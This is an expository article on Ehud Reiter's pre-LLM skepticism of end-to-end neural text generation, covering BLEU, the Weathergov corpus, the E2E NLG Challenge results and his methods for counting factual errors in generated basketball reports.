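# Ehud Reiter's skepticism of end-to-end neural text generation before large language models

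## What was Reiter objecting to, and what did he want instead?

Ehud Reiter is a computer scientist who spent most of his career at the University of Aberdeen working on programs that explain data in words. In blog posts from 2016 to 2021, he argued that neural networks trained to turn data straight into finished text produced false statements, were hard to control and were not ready for real use. Much of his field was moving towards such networks at the time.

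### From data to text

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2018) divides NLG systems by their input. Text-to-text systems, such as translators and summarizers, start from existing text. Data-to-text systems start from data such as sensor readings, match statistics, or the numbers from a weather model. Reiter worked on data-to-text systems, and his objections are about them.

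Reiter (2024), in *Natural Language Generation*, gives a small example, a program that reads a car's speed once a second and reports on the driving. It is rule-based, meaning that people wrote the rules by which it decides what to say and how to say it, and it works as a pipeline of five stages:

1. Signal analysis looks for patterns in the readings. Here it finds three stretches above the speed limit of 30, two of them on King Street and one on St Machar Drive.
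2. Data interpretation turns patterns into facts a reader might care about, in this case by grouping the two King Street stretches together.
3. Document planning chooses which facts to report and in what order. It keeps King Street and drops St Machar Drive, where the car only reached 32.
4. Microplanning settles the wording: the subject "you", the verb "speed" in the past tense, then "twice" and "on King Street".
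5. Surface realization applies the grammar and produces "You sped twice on King Street."

If the sentence comes out wrong, a programmer can look for the stage and the rule that caused the error. Simpler programs skip most of these stages and use templates, which are ready-made sentences with gaps for the data.

An end-to-end neural system replaces all five stages with one trained network. Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015), in *What to talk about and how?*, built one for weather forecasts. One part of the network encodes 36 weather records (temperature, cloud cover and so on) as lists of numbers. A second part weighs which records matter for the next word, and a third produces the forecast word by word. The whole network estimates

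P(text | data) = P(word 1 | data) × P(word 2 | word 1, data) × P(word 3 | words 1–2, data) × …

and training adjusts it to make the forecasts in the training set as probable as possible. Nobody tells the network which records a forecaster would mention. It has to pick that up from 25,000 pairs of records and forecasts. The attraction is that the same design can move to a new subject without anyone writing new rules, and Mei and colleagues also ran theirs on robot-soccer commentary. The network still has to make every decision the pipeline makes, as Reiter points out, but the decisions now sit in its weights, where a programmer cannot read them.

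The usual score for such systems was BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed in 2002 for machine translation. BLEU compares a system's output with reference texts, usually human-written, by counting the word sequences they share. For sequences of n words, the precision is

pₙ = (n-word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference) ÷ (all n-word sequences in the output)

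with both counts taken over the whole test set. A sequence earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so the output "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7, and not 7/7, against "The cat is on the mat." Very short outputs could still get high precision, so there is also a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the total length of the output and r the total length of the closest-matching references, BP is 1 when c > r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The standard score uses sequences of one to four words:

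BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU is the brevity penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions, and it runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't measure whether the text is true. Papineni and colleagues offered it as an understudy for human judges when developers need quick and frequent feedback.

### A builder of rule-based systems

Reiter received his PhD from Harvard in 1990, worked at CoGenTex, the company behind an early commercial forecast generator called FoG, and moved to Aberdeen in 1995. His best-known system there was SumTime, which generated weather forecasts. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005) studied how human forecasters put numbers into words and found that the forecasters disagreed, sometimes about what a given word meant. So the team gave SumTime consistent rules that avoided the disputed words, and forecast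 users who compared its texts with the human ones preferred SumTime's. The human texts were not the best available, because the forecasters varied in skill and worked under a lot of time pressure, as Reiter wrote in a May 2017 post, *You Need to Understand your Corpora!*

In 2009 Reiter co-founded Data2Text, which the text-generation firm Arria bought in 2013, and he worked at the two companies for many years. He therefore had a commercial interest in the argument, because Arria sold data-to-text systems that competed with neural methods. Reiter (2021) made the case against those methods in *Why neural language models don’t work well in NLG*, published on Arria's blog.

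### The complaints of 2016

In a December 2016 post, *Natural Language Generation and Machine Learning*, Reiter listed what annoyed him about the new work, starting with researchers who did not know the old work. At a major conference that year, he had heard a paper on neural weather forecasting that claimed to beat the state of the art, but he thought its forecasts looked considerably worse than those SumTime had produced 15 years earlier.

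Reiter did not name the paper, but one by Mei and colleagues at NAACL 2016, the North American computational linguistics conference, fits his description. Mei and colleagues call their task "a relatively new research area", and their review of related work does not mention FoG or SumTime. They did report a 59% relative improvement in BLEU over the best earlier result on the same data. So "state of the art" meant the best score on a shared data set, while Reiter was comparing the output with hand-built systems that nobody had scored on that data. His own verdict was also an impression, since he ran no side-by-side test.

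Reiter also objected to using BLEU to evaluate NLG systems. He accepted it as feedback during development, but called it meaningless as an evaluation because it correlated very weakly with human judgments and with how well people did a task using the text. A later experiment gives him some support, although in this case BLEU underrated the neural method. *Automated learning of templates for data-to-text generation* (van der Lee, Krahmer and Wubben, 2018) compared neural translation software with older methods on four sets of weather and sports texts. The neural system had no advantage in BLEU scores, but human judges rated its output highest.

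Reiter's third worry was how bad a system's worst outputs could be. Researchers reported average performance, but in his experience a trained system that usually wrote good text would occasionally write something bizarre. He compared this to lenders' statistical models, which had for years rejected his credit card applications although he had a steady job and had never missed a payment. He assumed the models' data included few people like him, who owned neither a house nor a car. This example is an analogy, his explanation of it is a guess, and in 2016 he had no error counts for neural text, but his point about averages doesn't depend on the credit cards. An odd caption may do no harm in an image search, whereas Reiter's systems summarized data for people about to make a decision.

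Reiter's last complaint was practical. A data-to-text network learns from data paired with texts that describe it, and no such pairs existed for most of the applications he cared about. He cited Regina Barzilay, a prominent researcher in machine learning for language, who had told the same 2016 conference that she had to abandon those methods on a hospital's problem for lack of training data. Researchers could pay for new pairs, as the organizers of the E2E NLG Challenge did for restaurant descriptions, or look for existing pairs online.

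### Weathergov

Weathergov was a collection of the second kind. Percy Liang and colleagues took 29,528 forecasts from weather.gov, the site of the US National Weather Service, and published them with the matching data in 2009. By 2017, quite a few papers at leading conferences had used the collection. Mei and colleagues, like others, treated its texts as human-written references.

Reiter looked at the Weathergov corpus in 2017 and doubted that people had written it. The texts were point forecasts, which describe the weather at one place over time, in the style of "Patchy frost before 8am. Otherwise, sunny, with a high near 64." Computers had been generating forecasts like that since the early 1990s, most large weather agencies used software for them, and the National Weather Service had long worked in this field. A rule-based NLG system had therefore probably produced the texts, perhaps with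 some human editing afterwards.

If so, the systems had learned, at least for weather, to imitate rules that somebody had already written by hand, which Reiter called reverse-engineering. Most of the papers had presented their methods as ways to build a generator without writing such rules. It was still unclear whether the same methods could learn from human forecasters, who disagree with one another about words, as his own team had found.

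Reiter wrote that a computer had "likely" written the texts. He called his account of the details a guess, said he was not very familiar with how the agency worked, and offered to defer to anyone who knew better. He also contacted Liang, who agreed that in retrospect it was likely. Van der Lee and colleagues kept this caution, writing "most likely". *Data sets for NLG*, a list for researchers on the Association for Computational Linguistics site, instead states as fact that the texts came from a template-based generator, and gives Reiter's post as its source.

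The objection is strong, but it also applies to the older statistical systems that researchers had trained on Weathergov for years before Mei and colleagues trained a neural one.

### The Goldberg exchange

In June 2017 the argument about standards became public. Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University who used neural networks himself, attacked a paper from a Montreal laboratory titled *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*. According to Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017), he said the paper oversold toy results, and he mocked test material that included the string "what everything they take everything away from". Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, answered that fields need time to adopt the best of each other's methods. Fernando Pereira of Google wrote on his blog, Earning My Turns, that the older statistical methods had also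 done much better on their own benchmarks than in real life.

In *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, Reiter sided with Goldberg. Goldberg had criticized papers in minor venues, but Reiter thought the top conferences had the same problem to a lesser degree. He described the NAACL talk again, said it had left him "absolutely horrified", and faulted it for relying on BLEU, for training on a rule-based system's output and for its presenter's ignorance of earlier work. (If this was the paper by Mei and colleagues, his complaint that it "just used BLEU" is slightly unfair, since they also measured how well the network selected records.) He said he would change his mind if he saw experiments with solid evaluation, suitable data and some knowledge of what existing NLG systems could do, and he asked for someone to explain how to measure a neural system's worst-case performance.

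Two years later he was more pessimistic about whether the field wanted such experiments. In *Do We Encourage Researchers to Use Inappropriate Data Sets?*, Reiter describes a junior researcher who asked him for Weathergov. Reiter explained the problem with it and suggested the SumTime corpus, which human forecasters had written. The researcher replied that Weathergov papers were much easier to publish, and that the first author of one had won a Google fellowship. When Reiter questioned the data behind a paper he was reviewing, another reviewer thought it unfair to reject the paper over data that earlier papers had used. Reiter wondered whether bad data sets were driving out good ones, as bad money is said to do in Gresham's law. Two anecdotes can't settle that, though one reader commented that he preferred data sets from prestigious venues because he assumed they were reliable and could spend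 less time checking them.

### Machine learning inside a framework of rules

Reiter objected to giving the whole job to one network, not to machine learning in general. SumTime used a trained classifier to decide whether a forecast's verb should stress the change in wind speed, the change in direction or both.

Reiter (2017), in *Embedding Machine Learning in a Rules-Based NLG System*, proposed using rules for choices that are simple and important, and trained models for choices that are complicated but matter less. A colleague had once shown him a trained forecast generator that wrote "winds 8-12 decreasing to 16-20", when the wind was increasing. A reader who notices such an error will stop trusting the forecasts, and choosing a verb with the right direction is simple, so a rule should do it. A trained model can choose between "increasing" and "rising", because that choice depends on the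 neighboring phrases in ways that are tedious to write down, and a poor pick does little damage. BLEU doesn't reflect this difference in importance, since it lowers the score equally for "rising" and "decreasing" when the only reference has "increasing".

Reiter wanted the overall program to stay rule-based and call on small trained models for particular decisions. He was less keen on the opposite arrangement, where rules propose several texts and a statistical model picks one. He had seriously tried it once, to keep texts within a length limit, and concluded that it was not the best approach. He had never seen anyone do a good job of adding rules to a neural network.

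Reiter's complaints applied less to using machine learning for wording, because a model can learn English usage from any large body of English, without paired data, and a clumsy sentence does less harm than a misleading one. He reported good experience with such a hybrid but offered no experiment comparing it with an end-to-end system. The hybrid also keeps the main drawback of rule-based systems. van der Lee and colleagues note that writing rules takes a lot of time and that covering every case is nearly impossible in many domains. Reiter's answer in 2017 was that testing often costs more than writing the code, and that learning the simple, important decisions would make testing even more expensive.

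Reiter's favorite illustration, in the December 2016 post and again in his 2024 book, is the choice between "a" and "an". The choice depends on sound, not spelling ("an umbrella" but "a university"), and he thought it would be madness to write rules for it word by word. A program can instead count which form appears more often before each word. He reports that "an umbrella" occurs about 9,500 times in Wikipedia and "a umbrella" 45 times, so the program would choose "an". Reiter wanted a rule for the few cases where counting fails, such as sums of money. People write "an £80 meal" because they say "eighty" before "pounds", though the pound sign is written first.

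## What did the E2E NLG Challenge show, and did Reiter read it correctly?

In 2017 Reiter had said he would change his mind about neural NLG if he saw experiments with solid evaluation, suitable data and some knowledge of existing systems. The E2E (end-to-end) NLG Challenge came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh released a new data set, invited anyone to build a generator for it, and paid people to compare the outputs. Teams could enter rule-based systems as well as neural ones. In their full report, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019), the organizers thank Reiter for a blog that inspired some of the research.

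### The task and the entries

Systems had to write a short description of a place to eat from a list of three to eight facts, such as its name, food, price range, customer rating and a nearby landmark. A person given the name The Wrestlers, a cheap price range and a rating of 1 out of 5 wrote, "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers." The organizers expected systems to express every fact in the list. The systems didn't have to find patterns in raw data or decide what was worth reporting, which is the work of the first three stages of Reiter's pipeline, so the challenge tested only the wording.

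The organizers collected 51,426 pairs of inputs and texts from crowd workers, whom they paid two cents a text. That was about ten times as many pairs as in earlier data sets of this kind, with an average of eight texts per input. For a fifth of the data, workers saw icons on a map instead of words, because a pilot study had found that pictures led to more natural and varied writing. Workers were supposed to mention everything in the input but weren't penalized for leaving things out. In a sample of 50 texts, the organizers found 20 that omitted or added information.

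Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems, and the teams chose 20 primary systems for human evaluation. Twelve of these were sequence-to-sequence networks, the same general design as Mei and colleagues' weather network. Three used other kinds of machine learning, two used rules or grammars, and three used templates. The organizers added TGen, their own sequence-to-sequence system, as a baseline. Seven of the twelve networks were not quite end-to-end, because they wrote a placeholder for each restaurant name and filled in the real name afterwards, as a template does.

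### Quality and naturalness

Crowd workers saw five outputs for the same input, from five systems picked at random, and scored them relative to one another. When judging quality, they saw the input and were asked about grammar, fluency, adequacy and "other important factors". When judging naturalness, they did not see the input and were asked whether a native speaker could have written each text. In both cases they had one human-written text for comparison. On the E2E NLG Challenge website, the organizers call quality the primary measure for a system in real use.

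The TrueSkill algorithm turned these scores into a ranking. It treats each set of five as ten head-to-head comparisons and keeps an estimate of every system's ability, which it adjusts more after a surprising result. The organizers ran it 200 times on different random samples of comparisons and recorded the range of ranks each system held in at least 95% of runs. Systems with overlapping ranges form a cluster and count as tied.

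The table gives Dušek and colleagues' results for five of the 21 systems. A "fully correct" text neither omitted nor added a fact, according to a script and according to crowd workers.

| System | Method | Quality rank | Naturalness rank | Fully correct (script) | Fully correct (workers) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | neural, with reranking | 1 | 2–3 | 91% | 74% | 0.66 |
| TUDA | hand-written templates | 2–4 | 5–10 | 100% | 74% | 0.57 |
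| TGen | neural, with reranking | 3–6 | 4–8 | 79% | 69% | 0.66 |
| CHEN | neural, no reranking | 20–21 | 2–4 | 11% | 27% | 0.59 |
| SHEFF2 | neural, no reranking | 20–21 | 1 | 5% | 26% | 0.54 |

SLUG, a neural system from the University of California, Santa Cruz, ranked first for quality. TUDA, a set of templates from the Technical University of Darmstadt, had the next-best score but shared its cluster with twelve other systems of every type. SHEFF2, a plain neural network from Sheffield, ranked first for naturalness but was in the bottom cluster for quality. Its sentences were short and fluent but usually left something out, and raters scoring naturalness were asked only whether a native speaker could have written them.

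Not all the template systems did well. Two teams extracted their templates automatically from the training texts, and both systems ranked below most of the neural systems on quality. Only 41% of FORGE3's outputs were fully correct according to the script, probably because its templates carried over noise from the data.

### Missing facts, invented facts and reranking

Both checks of the facts are somewhat unreliable. The script looks for phrases that usually express each attribute, and TUDA used so few phrasings that the patterns probably covered all of them, so its 100% score is a little generous. The workers reported added information in 19% of TUDA's texts, the highest figure for any system. This is hard to believe, since TUDA's templates fill in the given values, and the organizers did not verify the workers' answers. By the workers' figures, the best neural system and the best templates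 tie at 74%. SHEFF2 was the least accurate system on both checks.

Both checks also found more omissions than inventions. The script classed 88% of SHEFF2's texts as only omitting information and another 6% as both omitting and adding it. *Challenges in Neural NLG* (Dušek, 2019) breaks down the errors of a plain sequence-to-sequence network trained on the same data. Errors came to 15.94% of all attributes, with 15.77% missing, 0.11% given a wrong value and 0.06% invented. The test inputs had about seven attributes each, so roughly one text in a hundred would contain something false. Such errors were much rarer than omissions, but Reiter had complained that averages hide rare, bad errors of this kind.

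What separated the good networks from the bad ones was mostly reranking. TGen does it in three steps:

1. The network produces several candidate texts instead of one.
2. A second network reads each candidate and predicts which attributes it expresses.
3. Every difference between that prediction and the input costs the candidate a penalty, and the best candidate after penalties becomes the output.

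SLUG's reranker matches words and phrases to attributes and penalizes any attribute left without a match. On quality, all five networks in the bottom two clusters lacked a reranker, and every sequence-to-sequence system above them had one. The systems also differed in other ways, as the organizers point out, so the ranking alone doesn't establish that reranking made the difference. *Accuracy in Neural Text Generation* (Dušek, 2021) gives a more direct comparison, in which TGen got 4.27% of attributes wrong with its reranker and 15.94% without it. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018), the organizers' first summary of the results, called the sequence-to-sequence design "very capable, but requiring reranking to reach high-quality results".

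The networks left facts out largely because the workers who wrote the training texts had done the same. Dušek and others used the script to correct the inputs so that they matched what the workers had written. If a text didn't mention the price, for example, they removed the price from the input. They then retrained both systems. The plain network's error rate fell from 15.94% to 0.97%, and TGen's fell from 4.27% to 0.12%. The challenge was therefore partly a test of how well each method coped with careless examples.

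This makes the challenge weaker evidence against neural networks in general. But it gives little support to purely end-to-end methods, because someone had to write patterns by hand for each attribute to clean the data. In 2021 Dušek still described the hand-written templates as the only fully accurate entry, and wrote that neural generation did not guarantee accuracy.

### Cotto

Reiter heard the results presented in November 2018 at INLG, the international conference on language generation, in Tilburg. A few days later Reiter published *Hallucination in Neural NLG*. By hallucination he meant text that says something untrue, or at least something not in the input data. His main example came from the organizers' slides. The input described a coffee shop called Cotto, near The Bakers, and three neural systems got it wrong:

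- TGen added that Cotto had a low price range, which was not in the input.
- GONG, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, wrote "Cotto is a place near The Bakers", leaving out the coffee shop.
- SHEFF2 wrote "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers".

Reiter said that in medical, financial or engineering texts, the first and third errors would be "completely unacceptable" and the omission "very undesirable". He thought the same was probably true of many consumer products, since he would not be happy to go to Cotto for a cheap meal and find it expensive.

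The errors are real, and SHEFF2 made a similar one in another example that Dusek and colleagues print, where it described a coffee shop called Clowns as a pub. But Reiter picked three failures and didn't say how often such errors occurred. The organizers' published version of the Cotto example has five outputs, two of them correct, one from a template system and one from a neural network (a variant of SLUG). His post does not mention that a neural system had won on quality, or that omissions were much more common than the hallucinations in his title. He named reranking as one of several ideas for reducing the problem but said he wouldn't discuss it. Discussing it might have helped his case, because TGen and GONG both used reranking and still got Cotto wrong.

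### Would BLEU have preferred the pub?

Reiter was more interested in evaluation, because BLEU doesn't measure whether a text is true. He gave the example of a reference text that reads "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers." He guessed that BLEU would probably score the false sentence about the pub higher than a true but slightly clumsy version, "Cotto is a coffee shop. It is located near The Bakers."

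He didn't do the calculation. If each full stop counts as a word, the reference has 9 words, the false text has 8 and the true text has 13.

| | False ("pub") | True (two sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 7/8 | 9/13 |
| Two-word sequences | 5/7 | 7/12 |
| Three-word sequences | 3/6 | 5/11 |
| Four-word sequences | 1/5 | 3/10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Brevity penalty | e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.882 | 1 |
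| BLEU | 0.441 | 0.484 |

Reiter's guess is narrowly wrong on standard BLEU. The false sentence matches the reference slightly better and scores lower only because it is one word too short. If BLEU stopped at three-word sequences, the false sentence would score higher, 0.60 to 0.57.

The broader point still holds. GONG's vague "Cotto is a place near The Bakers" gets 0.441, the same score as the false sentence with "pub", because the two differ in a single word and neither word is in the reference.

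BLEU is meant for whole test sets, so a single sentence with a single reference is a poor test of it, but BLEU also matched human ratings poorly in the full results. CHEN was in the bottom cluster on quality, and only about a tenth of its texts were fully correct according to the script, yet it had a higher BLEU score than TUDA. When the organizers compared BLEU with human ratings of individual texts, the correlation was below 0.2 for every system, on both quality and naturalness.

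Reiter wrote that the best remedy was proper human evaluation, but the Cotto example is awkward for him. The crowd worker who rated it gave 100 to a correct sentence, 85 each to the outputs from TGen and GONG, and 82 to the false sentence that called Cotto a pub. The false sentence came last, and TrueSkill uses only the order, but 82 is a mild score for something completely unacceptable. This was only one worker on one example. For Clowns, where SHEFF2 got the type of place wrong and also left out the customer rating, a worker gave its output 20, against 100 for the best outputs. Even so, asking people to rate overall quality is different from asking them to check facts. Reiter also suggested a metric that extracts the content of a text and compares it with the input. The organizers' script does this for restaurants, though its patterns wouldn't work for another subject.

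Reiter ended by noting that BLEU predicted human judgments reasonably well for machine translation. He reasoned that either neural translators didn't hallucinate or their users didn't mind, and found both possibilities surprising. A reader in Denmark replied that Google's translator kept changing prices in Danish kroner into Swedish or Norwegian ones, and suspected that such errors were too rare in test sets to affect the correlation. Reiter thought this was a good point and linked it to his older worry about worst-case performance.

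### Hours or weeks

The challenge also produced some evidence about how long systems took to build. Neural papers often said in their introductions that the new methods made this faster, and Reiter was "sick of" reading the claim without any evidence. When a colleague asked him in May 2020 what was known, he answered in *Is building neural NLG faster than rules NLG?* that there was no solid data, and that the weak data available suggested rule-based systems were faster to build.

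His best example was TUDA, because its builders, Puzikov and Gurevych, had also built a neural system for the same task. In *E2E NLG Challenge* (2018), they describe noticing that most of the training texts mentioned the attributes in a similar order. They wrote one long template in that order, cut it into pieces, and added rules to drop the pieces for missing attributes and fix awkward phrasings. They checked 100 outputs from each system and found 49 cases of dropped content from the neural model, which had no reranker, and none from the templates. They entered the templates even though the neural model had the higher BLEU score, 0.71 against 0.61 on the development data.

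Reiter reports that the templates took a few hours and that the pair told him the neural system had taken a few weeks. In the version of the paper on the challenge website, Puzikov and Gurevych put the templates at roughly three hours and the neural model at about a month, plus several days of tuning. Reiter called this a difference of at least an order of magnitude, then gave two reasons to distrust it. The pair had built the neural system first, so they already understood the data and knew what a good text looked like when they started on the templates, which makes the templates look quicker to build than they were. In the other direction, the month leaves out the several person-months other people had spent collecting the training data.

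The older comparison Reiter discussed dates from 2008, when Anja Belz trained a generator to do part of the job of SumTime, his system for writing weather forecasts. Human judges found no significant difference in quality. Belz put her own effort at three person-months, one spent and two estimated, and Reiter had told her that the matching parts of SumTime took twelve. But his twelve months included research on word choice, building tools, a dead end, writing papers and making the software robust enough for daily use. As he understood it, Belz's figure covered only the programming of a research prototype. He guessed that SumTime would have taken one or two months on the same terms. He may well be right, but he was estimating from memory about a system he built, and his estimate reverses the only comparison that went against him.

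Reiter said a fair test of whether rules or machine learning was faster to develop would need systems of similar quality and robustness, built with similar tools by developers of similar skill, since a very good programmer can be ten times as productive as a poor one. He knew of nobody who had run such a test, so he concluded that no one knew the answer scientifically. In his opinion, rules were no slower for data-to-text systems and might be faster, even before counting the cost of the training data. But for single tasks such as word choice, he thought machine learning was probably both faster and better.

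One reader objected that people who write rules need example texts too. Reiter agreed, but said that one example was essential, ten were highly desirable and a hundred were very useful, which is still far fewer than 50,000.

The restaurant task also suited templates unusually well. It had eight attributes, most of them with only a handful of possible values, and a system never had to choose what to leave out. Three hours of work produced accurate text with very little variety. Apart from restaurant names, TUDA used 57 different words and punctuation marks across the whole test set, compared with 542 in a set of one human text per input. SLUG's output also had little variety, with only 74.

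## Why did he say neural systems were not ready for real use?

From 2019 to 2021, Reiter opposed using end-to-end neural systems in real applications, mainly because they made too many factual errors and the organizations that would use them couldn't change what the systems wrote. He now had error counts, which he had lacked in 2016.

### Accuracy before fluency

Reiter held that readers care more about whether a text is true than about how well it reads. In *Does Deep Learning Prefer Readability over Accuracy?* (January 2019), he cited an old evaluation of SumTime in which people compared two weather forecasts for accuracy, readability and overall appropriateness. When they found one forecast more accurate and the other more readable, they called the more accurate one more appropriate in 55% of cases and the more readable one in 18%. The other 27% were presumably ties. The figures come from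 a 2009 study by Reiter and Belz of how well automatic scores such as BLEU match human judgments of weather forecasts.

That is a preference of about three to one among people judging weather forecasts. Reiter also made a stronger claim, that users will prefer a clunky but always accurate system to one that reads very well but misleads them in a few cases. The SumTime judges never faced that choice, because they compared single forecasts. Reiter defended the claim in *Generated Texts Must Be Accurate!* (September 2019) by arguing that readers can still find the facts in a badly written text, though doing so is a nuisance, while an inaccurate text may lead to a bad decision. Companies like Arria also worried about lawsuits.

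### Choosing content and wording together

Reiter suspected that the end-to-end design was partly to blame. In a pipeline, the early stages determine most of what a text claims and the later ones determine how it reads, so improving the wording rarely changes the facts. An end-to-end network chooses content and wording together, so it can produce a smoother sentence that is less accurate. To prevent this, developers would have to make the score it is trained to improve reflect how much accuracy matters. The usual training does not do this, since it counts a wrong temperature as just one wrong word.

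Reranking had helped with the restaurant descriptions, but Reiter doubted that it would work for something like Babytalk, a project that summarized data from intensive care for newborn babies, because software would have to work out what each candidate text claimed. He thought it might be easier to build an accurate text from scratch than to check one that a network had written. By contrast, Sam Wiseman and colleagues, who had built a neural generator for basketball reports, argued in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) that extracting facts from a finished text was "significantly easier than generation itself".

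*Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared pipeline and end-to-end systems. Each system took up to seven facts, such as a person's birthplace and occupation, and wrote a short text from them. The pipeline version ordered the facts, grouped them into sentences, chose the phrasing, chose names and pronouns, and then used rules to set verb forms and articles. The end-to-end version generated the text directly from the facts. The researchers built each version with two types of network, a GRU, which reads its input one item at a time, and a Transformer, which can take in the whole input at once. Five of the fifteen topics appeared only in the test data. Crowd workers rated the texts from 1 to 7 for fluency and how clearly they expressed the data.

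| System | Fluency, familiar topics | Meaning, familiar topics | Fluency, new topics | Meaning, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, pipeline | 5.51 | 5.48 | 4.91 | 4.67 |
| GRU, end-to-end | 5.40 | 5.21 | 3.45 | 3.03 |
| Transformer, pipeline | 5.53 | 5.49 | 4.05 | 3.64 |
| Transformer, end-to-end | 5.38 | 5.15 | 4.32 | 3.81 |

On familiar topics, end-to-end networks scored slightly lower than pipelines on both fluency and meaning, whereas trading accuracy for fluency should have raised their fluency scores. The gap in meaning was more than twice the gap in fluency, but only the GRU's gap in meaning was statistically significant. On new topics, the end-to-end GRU did far worse than the pipeline GRU, while the end-to-end Transformer did slightly, but not significantly, better than the pipeline Transformer.

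The difference was much larger when two of the researchers checked a sample of texts themselves. They found that 41% of the end-to-end GRU's texts and 53% of the end-to-end Transformer's had content that wasn't in the input, compared with 1% and 8% for the pipelines. Given four facts about Ace Wilder, a Swedish singer, the end-to-end Transformer wrote "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." The pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder (born in Sweden) was Songwriter", which is clumsy and leaves out two facts but is true.

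The study supports Reiter's preference for separate stages but doesn't clearly support his explanation. The pipelines had the advantage of learning from worked examples of each intermediate step, which the end-to-end networks did not have. No system had to decide which facts to report, the step where Reiter expected trouble. Both designs were neural, so the results are evidence only against doing everything in one network.

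### The exchange with "Sam"

Reiter's September 2019 post came out of a reading group at Aberdeen that had looked at neural systems for writing reports of basketball games. The reports got numbers wrong, put players on the wrong team and named next opponents who were not in the data. Reiter was most surprised that the researchers who built the systems did not seem to regard these errors as a major problem.

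A commenter called Sam, evidently Wiseman, found this "a somewhat strange take". He wrote that the whole point of the *Challenges* paper was that neural systems were not factually accurate. The paper had proposed automatic checks for accuracy, and later papers reported the results alongside BLEU. Reiter replied that he had not meant Sam's papers, but he didn't think much of their human evaluation, in which workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, had checked individual sentences. He thought someone who knew the sport should fact-check the whole report. If Sam thought the cheaper method was good enough, Reiter said, he should test how well it predicted the results of careful checking by an expert.

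Sam conceded that he had not shown this, but doubted that checking something as mundane as a basketball report needed an expert. He also thought that the field would struggle to make progress without automatic checks. Reiter answered that when his group tried to fact-check the reports, they needed help from someone who knew more about basketball. He said he would remain skeptical of crowdsourced accuracy checks until someone produced evidence for them.

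Sam was right that Reiter's post had been unfair to at least some neural researchers. Reiter more or less accepted this, saying he wished "all" of them cared about accuracy and not just "some".

### Bucks against Knicks

The following April, in *Accuracy Errors Go Beyond Getting Facts Wrong*, Reiter published a neural system's report of a game between the Milwaukee Bucks and the New York Knicks, with the mistakes marked by someone who knew basketball. The simplest mistakes were wrong facts, such as putting a Sunday game on a Wednesday. The report gave the Knicks 18 turnovers and then 21 in the same sentence, when the correct number was 16. It also said a player had passed 20 points for the first time that season, right after giving two players' scores as 16 and eight.

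Other mistakes involved no wrong number or name. The report called the Knicks' three-point shooting "a meager 36 percent", but the league average was 35% and the Bucks made only 25%. It named Khris Middleton next to the Bucks' leading scorer, as if he had been a key player, though five of his teammates had scored more. Reiter wasn't sure whether giving a fact too much importance counted as an accuracy error. A report on another game contained a clearer error. It said that six of the Suns had reached double figures and that Mike Conley "led the way with 24 points", but Conley had scored his 24 points for the other team.

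The annotator also rejected the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage", because those players had done no better than the rest. A second expert accepted it. The frontcourt usually means three of the five players on court, so they would do most of the damage even if they played only as well as the others. Checking these reports therefore took some knowledge of basketball, but even people who had it could disagree.

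### Counting the errors

Reiter and his PhD student Craig Thomson turned this kind of marking into a method. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), they had three people read each report, mark every error, categorize it and supply a correction. Thomson and Reiter then combined the three versions by majority. They applied the method to 21 reports averaging 289 words, seven from each of three neural systems, including the one by Wiseman and colleagues. The examples in the table come from a text they put together for illustration.

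| Category | Example | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A first-half score of 59 that should be 46 | 184 |
| Name (person, place, team or day) | "Monday" for a Wednesday game | 105 |
| Word | "out-scored", of the team that was behind | 80 |
| Context | A player mentioned as if he were on the other team | 19 |
| Not checkable | A player's scoring average partway through a season | 6 |
| Other | | 3 |
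| No majority | | 21 |

The reports contained 418 errors in total, about 20 per report, or one every 15 words. The newest system averaged 15 errors per report, but its reports covered different games, so the comparison isn't fair.

The annotators were Mechanical Turk workers, which is surprising after what Reiter had told Sam, but Thomson and Reiter chose them carefully. They took only highly rated workers with a US bachelor's degree, paid about $20 an hour, and tested candidates on a report with known errors. Candidates had to find at least 70% of the errors to pass. Of the 18 people who took the test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, one passed but did no further work, and three passed and annotated every report. Those three all regularly played or watched basketball. Thomson and Reiter also annotated the reports themselves and got similar results, and Reiter wrote in a November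 2020 post that the agreement was good.

This was the kind of evidence he had asked Sam for, and it partly supports each of them. Basketball fans found through Mechanical Turk could do the job, as Sam had suspected, but most of the people who responded were unable or unwilling to do it. Thomson and Reiter thought that crowd workers probably couldn't check texts in specialized fields such as medicine.

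They also tested the automatic check from the *Challenges* paper. It found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it couldn't detect other kinds of error, so it caught roughly a quarter of all the errors. Neural systems had been scoring above 90% on this check. Extracting facts from reports like these was harder than Wiseman and colleagues had hoped.

The count of 20 mistakes per report may be low by Reiter's earlier standard. In 2019 he wrote that a statement missing from the data was inaccurate even if it was true, but the 2020 method counted only false statements. In *Finding creative solutions to detect mistakes in neural-NLG narratives* (2021), written for Arria, Reiter again reported about 20 mistakes per report (1,214 in 60 reports). But Thomson and Reiter explain in *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* that the same three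 people had annotated texts from the same three systems throughout. These counts are weak evidence about neural systems for other subjects.

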